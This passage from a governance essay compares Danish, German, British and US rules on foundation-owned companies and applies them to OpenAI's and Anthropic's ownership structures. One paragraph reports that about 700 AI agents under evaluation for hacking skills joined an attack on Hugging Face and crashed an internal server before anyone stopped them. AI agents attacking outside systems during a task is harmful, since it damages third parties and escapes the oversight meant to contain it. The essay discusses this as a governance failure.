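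Danish law forbids a foundation from returning money to its founder or paying its directors more than a normal fee. In one case, the Authority required the recipients of such payments to repay DKK 837,000 with interest. It also held two other directors, both retired accountants, liable for anything the foundation couldn't recover, and declared them unfit to serve. The whole board had resigned by then, so a count of formal dismissals would miss this case.

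The law worked here, but the Authority started its investigation only after the founder's heirs complained in July 2016, and most foundations have no disappointed heirs to check the accounts. The Authority took 14 months to reach a decision. More than half of the repayment was due from the founder's estate.

The Authority does sometimes find problems itself. It began questioning the Emilie og Peter Lunds Fond in July 2022 after reading the foundation's annual report. Its decision (Erhvervsstyrelsen, 2024) included an order to the board and covered extra work by the chair, conflicts of interest and disclosure.

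In other cases, foundations did not spend their money on their purpose. Eldar and Orberg describe a foundation that spent all its income on a vacation house used mainly by its directors, until the Authority intervened and the board had to sell it. Another foundation earned large surpluses for years without distributing anything, and said its businesses needed the money because of fierce competition. The regulators looked at the capital it had built up and told it to start making distributions.

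The Authority says it checks legality and does not assess ordinary business decisions. The case of the hoarded surpluses shows that the two can overlap, because the regulators had to decide that the board's business reason wasn't good enough. They also rejected the reasons given by the foundation whose company paid out only 6% of its surplus. Its board cited the company's business investments and direct donations, but the regulators said the board should have used its power as a shareholder to secure adequate distributions.

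The Authority may intervene rarely because most boards behave well, perhaps because they know it could act, or because it misses a lot of misconduct. The Danish figures don't show which, but the cases suggest that supervision works best against improper payments and obvious neglect of the charter. It offers little protection against a board that defers to managers. The Authority could not have told the Novo Nordisk Foundation to replace the company's chief executive sooner, or judged whether the foundation was right to force out the company's board.

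### Germany and Britain

Each German state supervises the foundations based there and, like the Danish Authority, checks that they act legally. This supervision covers only bodies that are legally foundations, and neither Bosch's charity nor the partnership that holds the company's votes is one. A German founder can thus avoid foundation supervision by choosing another legal form, although the tax office still checks that a charity uses its money for charitable purposes.

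In England and Wales, the Charity Commission supervises charities and can remove trustees for serious misconduct or mismanagement. A charity may own an ordinary trading company to earn money. British law also has separate rules for "social investments", in which a charity invests in a company that pursues both a financial return and a social purpose. Eldar and Orberg consider this an advantage over continental Europe, where the law has no clear framework for such companies.

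The Danish regulator opens 32 checks a year. That may be effective, but it seems too few to support Eldar and Orberg's statement that the rules on distributions in Denmark, Britain and most other European countries are "rigorously enforced". Bosch's very low payouts also suggest that a duty to make reasonable distributions leaves boards a great deal of freedom.

### Why American law nearly ended the form

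Before 1969, many American foundations controlled companies. The Treasury's 1965 report found that some of these foundations put off charitable spending indefinitely and reinvested the profits even when the business did not need the money. Some were in effect family firms with a tax advantage. A donor could also combine his own shares with the foundation's to control a company. Foundation managers spent time on the business that they should have spent looking for good projects to fund.

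Congress responded in 1969 by requiring private foundations to distribute at least 5% of their assets each year and restricting their dealings with insiders. It also limited them to 20% of a company's voting shares, counting shares held by major donors and their relatives. If a donor's family owns 15% of a company, the foundation can normally hold only 5%. A foundation that exceeds the limit and doesn't sell in time can owe a tax of up to twice the value of the excess shares.

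The rules on payouts and insiders deal directly with most of the abuses in the Treasury's report. The 20% limit also rules out foundations that control a company and spend the income well. The best argument for the limit is that a regulator can count shares far more easily than it can tell whether a donor is steering the foundation.

Congress later made an exception for companies wholly owned by a foundation, such as the food company Newman's Own. To qualify, the company must also pay out all its net operating income to charity, and most of the foundation's directors must be people who are not company directors or officers and not relatives of a major donor. This makes limits on board overlap, which the Danish code only recommends, a binding condition.

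Eldar and Orberg note that this exception removes the danger that outside investors pose, because a company using it can't have any. A company that needs outside capital therefore can't use it, and Novo Nordisk would be far from qualifying.

A private foundation can also hold a company as a "program-related investment". The investment must significantly further the foundation's charitable purpose, and the foundation must show that it would not have invested otherwise. The foundation must also monitor how the company uses the money and report to the tax authorities. These rules suit a socially oriented company much better than one that only earns money for charity.

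The strict rules apply only to private foundations, which usually get most of their money from one donor or a small group. Hospitals, universities and charities with broad public support are public charities, and they can control companies with few restrictions. As a public charity, OpenAI's nonprofit avoided the 20% limit set in 1969. The Hershey trust avoids it as a supporting organization, a charity that exists to support another one, in this case the school. The trust was still subject to the attorney general's interventions.

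Patagonia, the American clothing company, found another way around the limit. Like Bosch, it separates voting rights from profits. A nonprofit receives the profits, and a separate trust controls the company and is supposed to keep its production environmentally sustainable.

| Nonprofit owner | Can it control a company? | Must it distribute money? |
|---|---|---|
| Danish enterprise foundation | Yes | Yes, but it can keep reasonable reserves |
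| Charity in England and Wales | Yes, through a trading company | Yes, a reasonable amount |
| US private foundation | Only under an exception | Yes, at least 5% of its assets a year |
| US public charity | Yes | No general minimum |

How American law treats a nonprofit therefore depends mainly on where its money came from. Eldar and Orberg argue that this makes little sense, because a public charity with thousands of donors may still defer to a single investor. They also find no adequate explanation in the 1965 report for treating public charities and private foundations so differently.

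### What a better regulator could do

For income-generating companies, Eldar and Orberg want a general duty to make reasonable distributions, from the company to the nonprofit and from the nonprofit to its cause. Denmark's experience shows such a duty can stop a foundation from hoarding everything or nearly everything. But suppose a company earns DKK 100 million and pays its foundation DKK 30 million because it wants to build a factory with the rest. To call that unreasonable, the regulator would have to decide whether the factory was a good idea. A fixed minimum like the American 5% avoids this problem, but could force a foundation to take money from a company that badly needs it.

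The proposal to keep co-investors off the nonprofit's board would be easier to enforce, because a regulator can check who owns shares. Denmark's new disclosure rules already cover directors' relatives and stakes of 5% or more in firms that deal with the foundation. Lawmakers could extend the same approach to stakes in the controlled company. A regulator could then remove a director without judging the company's strategy. However, the rule would not keep out former executives who own no shares.

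Socially oriented companies are the hardest to supervise. Eldar and Orberg suggest that independent bodies could certify some of them, for example by checking whether Greyston Bakery still follows its hiring policy. They concede that certification may not work when the mission is a general public benefit, such as environmental sustainability or the responsible use of AI. For those companies, they would rely on government supervisors and tax agencies, which they expect to be most useful when a company has largely abandoned its mission.

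That is a realistic view of what regulators can do, but it leaves gradual mission drift mostly unchecked. The Danish Authority needed 14 months for a case about dividends and rent, even though the law was fairly clear and the payments were documented. A company that slowly gives up its mission may never make an unlawful payment. Its board can defend each step, such as launching a product early or closing a costly program, as an ordinary business decision. A regulator of this kind is not supposed to judge those decisions.

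## What carries over to AI developers controlled by nonprofits

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure on the condition that its nonprofit owner keep the power to stop the release of an AI model. They were trying to protect the company's mission without judging its business decisions themselves. Few Danish foundations have had a job like the nonprofit's, so their record is only a partial guide to how well it will do.

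### OpenAI's structure in December 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Their shared mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work.

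When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tax filing valued the foundation's shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

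The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the full $122 billion paid for new shares, the earlier owners kept 730/852, or 85.7%, of the company. The foundation would then own 85.7% of 26%, or 22.3%. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, gives the same estimate.

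This dilution doesn't affect the foundation's control, which comes from special Class N shares. These let it appoint every company director, however little of the capital it owns. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out that the foundation could sell its whole economic stake and still choose the board. The foundation can also remove directors at any time, but Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that this right is not exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director, though only the foundation can appoint a replacement.

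Unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which can't sell its A shares, OpenAI's foundation may give up its Class N shares if its board decides to. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's foundation to give the state at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

The OpenAI Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. When the foundation appointed Christiano, it explained that both men attend company board meetings without a vote. Delaware had given the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment met that deadline with only weeks to spare.

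Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive, has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
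- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers.

Some of these ties matter more than others. A big bank can change software suppliers, while Taylor's company would have trouble if OpenAI withdrew its models. California requires a majority of the directors on OpenAI's company board to be independent but lets that board decide who qualifies, so the directors judge one another's independence.

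### The power to stop a release

The most important condition concerns the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair cannot be a company director but receives all the information company directors regularly get.

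California added terms requiring the company to lend the foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. The company must also publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

On paper, this goes well beyond anything in Danish law. A state supervisor would hesitate to tell a company to delay a product, but the committee can do it. But OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security". Suppose the company wants to release a model in March, ahead of a rival, and its testers would like to continue until June. Directors may weigh the lost revenue only if this is a commercial decision rather than a safety decision, so whoever classifies it has a lot of influence over the outcome.

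In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. But Kolter didn't say when or why the committee acted, so we can't tell whether OpenAI ever had to give up much as a result.

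A harder test came that summer, when about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills. On June 27, staff traced agents' suspicious behavior to this evaluation but saw no need to stop it. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, after agents had crashed an internal server. The company took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack.

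Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. It also found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. If part-time directors learn about problems only from the managers responsible for them, the power to halt a release will often come too late. In this case, halting the release might not have helped at all, because the harm happened during testing.

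### OpenAI on the Foundation Governance Index

OpenAI scores low on Hansmann and Thomsen's index. In *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, Wehner (2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially filed for a stock listing but had not settled on a date, so the table also shows what its score would be after a listing.

| Feature | Now | Listed | Reason |
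|---|---|---|---|
| Board separation | 0 | 0 | Nine foundation directors sit on the company's board; the limit is two |
| Private minority owners | 1 | 0 | Outsiders own most of the capital, but their shares would become publicly traded |
| Listed shares | 0 | 1 | The shares do not trade on an exchange yet |
| Multiple companies | 0 | 0 | OpenAI Group is the only company the foundation is known for controlling |
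| Physical separation | 0 | 0 | OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco; a separate foundation office would earn a point |
| General charitable purpose | 0 | 0 | The mission is broad but concerns AGI |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | |

A generous scorer could add one point for the mission's breadth and another if the foundation has its own address. The average Danish score was 2.1.

A stock market listing would leave OpenAI's total on the index unchanged, because the company would lose one point and gain another. Yet it would expose the company to a daily share price and to many new investors who want a return. A separate office also counts as much in the index as ending most of the overlap between the boards, which would require seven directors to give up a seat.

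The larger problem is that Hansmann and Thomsen tested the index against return on assets. At OpenAI, an owner that does its job will sometimes lower profits. If a new model would earn $500 million a month and the committee delays it for two months to fix a flaw, the company gives up $1 billion in revenue. Judged by return on assets, the delay would count against the foundation. A higher score on the index might go with better or worse protection of the mission, and the Danish data don't show which.

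The index also gives no credit for the committee's powers and takes no notice of directors' business ties.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the Danish foundations received mature companies that could largely fund themselves, but OpenAI needs far more money than it earns. When it restructured, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). Carlsberg can turn down an investor and keep brewing, but if OpenAI did the same, it would soon have to shrink its plans. This dependence gives investors influence even without votes, a danger that Eldar and Orberg stress again in *Is It Really About Purpose?*, a summary of their argument.

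The restructuring reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, which gave up its exclusive right to supply the company's computing. A stock listing could reduce it further by spreading ownership among many investors. They would find it harder to influence the board than one large partner does, because they would have to coordinate. A falling share price could still put pressure on the board.

Danish foundation directors usually have to work out what a dead founder would have wanted. At OpenAI, co-founder Sam Altman runs the company and sits on the foundation's board, so he can tell the other directors what he wants. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. By contrast, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's new board stayed in place after investors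 objected. One reason for the difference is that much of an AI developer's value lies in what its staff know, which they can take to a rival.

The third and most important difference is that a Danish charter seldom requires a company to give up profit, while OpenAI's mission may require it to hold back a product that would sell well. The comparisons of foundation-owned firms don't show how an owner behaves in that position. The sustainability scores are the closest evidence, but good scores often cost a company little.

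The foundation's new wealth makes such a decision harder. At an $852 billion valuation, a 1% fall would cut the value of its 22.3% stake by about $1.9 billion. That is more than 45 times the $41 million the foundation gave away in 2025, though it held its shares for only two months of that year. Its directors can't keep the money for themselves, but they may hesitate to halt a model if that would shrink their future grants for disease research. The warrant gives them more reason to hesitate, because it pays out only if the company grows enormously.

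Eldar and Orberg note that the restructuring appears to move OpenAI from the socially oriented model toward the income-generating one. Taylor's testimony in the Musk case fits this reading. He called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. If the other directors agree with him, the foundation could succeed as a charity but oversee the company weakly, much as Bosch's charity pays for good causes and leaves the business to others.

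### The Hershey comparison

In his 2025 essay, Kurie, an anthropologist who grew up in Hershey and wrote a book about its trust, compared OpenAI to the chocolate company. In both cases, a charity controls a large business while owning little more than a quarter of its capital. Kurie is hopeful because, he argues, charity law gives the public a check it lacks over other companies. If OpenAI's foundation abandons its purpose, the state can sue it, whereas an ordinary public benefit corporation answers mainly to its shareholders. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than sixty California groups, is pressing officials to use that power.

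Kurie also gives reasons for doubt. The same small group runs the charity and the company, and a mission to benefit all of humanity is broad enough to justify almost any decision. The foundation also plans grants to protect society from the risks of advanced AI, including risks that OpenAI's own models create, and these grants could make those models easier to sell.

Hershey is a less encouraging precedent than Kurie suggests. The state intervened, but it served the town at the expense of the school. OpenAI's agreement with California reflects similar local interests. Its first term keeps both headquarters in the state, and its preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. If a safety measure threatened thousands of California jobs, a future attorney general might protect the jobs instead.

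Investors worry about the same power for a different reason. Darryll Jones, who writes about nonprofit law, quotes a Financial Times article that uses Hershey to warn OpenAI's future shareholders that state supervision can be unpredictable. Jones is more concerned about who will stop a charity from letting its company pursue profit at the public's expense. He thinks the attorneys general could in theory stop it, and that shareholders who knowingly bought into a public benefit corporation would have little ground to complain.

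California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). California is a far more active supervisor than Denmark. However, suing a company after an incident is a different task from ensuring that its owner's directors ask the right questions beforehand.

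For now, the sceptics have the better evidence. The foundation has unusually strong powers and has used them at least twice. But most of the people who would have to use those powers against the company also help to run it, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that they may not learn of problems in time to act.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with a different arrangement. Stokel-Walker reports from the company's prospectus that an independent trust appoints a majority of its directors and that the founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trustees may not hold Anthropic stock directly.

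Anthropic's trust resembles Bosch's partnership because both have power over the board without a significant claim on the profits. The trustees would lose no grant money if Anthropic delayed a model, which is an advantage over OpenAI's foundation. But Bosch's partnership has 93% of all votes, while Anthropic's trust shares power with the people who run the company. If directors chosen by the trust replaced a founder as chief executive, the founders could still vote down proposals that need shareholders' approval.

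The Danish findings apply even less here than at OpenAI, because Hansmann and Thomsen studied only foundations with more than half the votes. Much of the trust's independence depends on how easily the company or its shareholders could change the trust's powers. Fortune reported that these powers don't expire but can be amended.

### Lessons for the design of a nonprofit owner

The best-supported lesson is that directors don't need a financial interest in the company. Danish foundation directors receive fixed fees and no shares, yet their companies earn about as much as others, and studies in several countries have found similar results. This is fairly strong evidence that excluding people with a stake does a company little harm. The evidence that it protects a mission is weaker, and consists mainly of Eldar and Orberg's argument about motives and the example of Hershey trustees who earned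 extra fees from the companies they oversaw. But because the exclusion seems to do little harm, even weak evidence of a benefit is enough to justify it. OpenAI's foundation could stop appointing directors whose firms do business with the company.

The foundation could also reduce its own financial interest. After a listing, it could gradually sell shares, invest the money elsewhere and keep its Class N rights. Bracy presents this as a risk for investors, but it would help the safety mission because the charity would lose less money by halting a model. Bosch shows the danger of going this far: when the people who vote have no stake in the profits, much depends on whether they are independent of the managers.

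The evidence for limiting board overlap is moderate. Danish companies did better when no more than two foundation directors sat on their boards, though chance or company size could explain much of the difference. The collapse of Eik Banki shows more directly what can go wrong when the same people approve both sides of a decision. OpenAI says its overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but a foundation can stay informed without sharing most of its directors with the company. Kolter and Christiano already attend company meetings as observers, and other foundation directors could do the same.

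There is also moderate evidence that an active supervisor helps, provided its rules are easy to check. The Danish authority recovered improper payments, and Pennsylvania capped trustees' pay. At OpenAI, a second foundation-only director was appointed after a requirement set a clear number and a deadline. Supervisors have done much worse with questions of judgment, and Pennsylvania's attorney general made the Hershey trust's position worse. Delaware and California could therefore add requirements that are easy to check, such as a minimum number of oversight staff or a deadline for telling the committee about a serious incident.

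The evidence on giving a foundation its own staff is weak and mixed. Companies whose foundations had a separate address earned more, but those whose foundations had a full-time chief executive earned less. The case for separate staff is stronger at AI developers, because a committee can't judge a model from managers' summaries alone. OpenAI's foundation can already demand staff from the company, but it would do better to hire its own, because employees on loan may hesitate to criticize managers they will work for again.

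Outside appointment has the weakest support, because the evidence comes from a few cases with conflicting results. The Royal Danish Academy's right to choose the Carlsberg Foundation's directors makes it hard for managers to fill the board with allies, but in Italy a similar power let local politicians dominate banking foundations. Neither Delaware nor California gave an outside body any seats on the board of OpenAI's foundation. A scientific academy could fill two or three without taking over the board. It would have to look hard for people who understand the technology and have no history with the company, since even Christiano led research at OpenAI until 2021.
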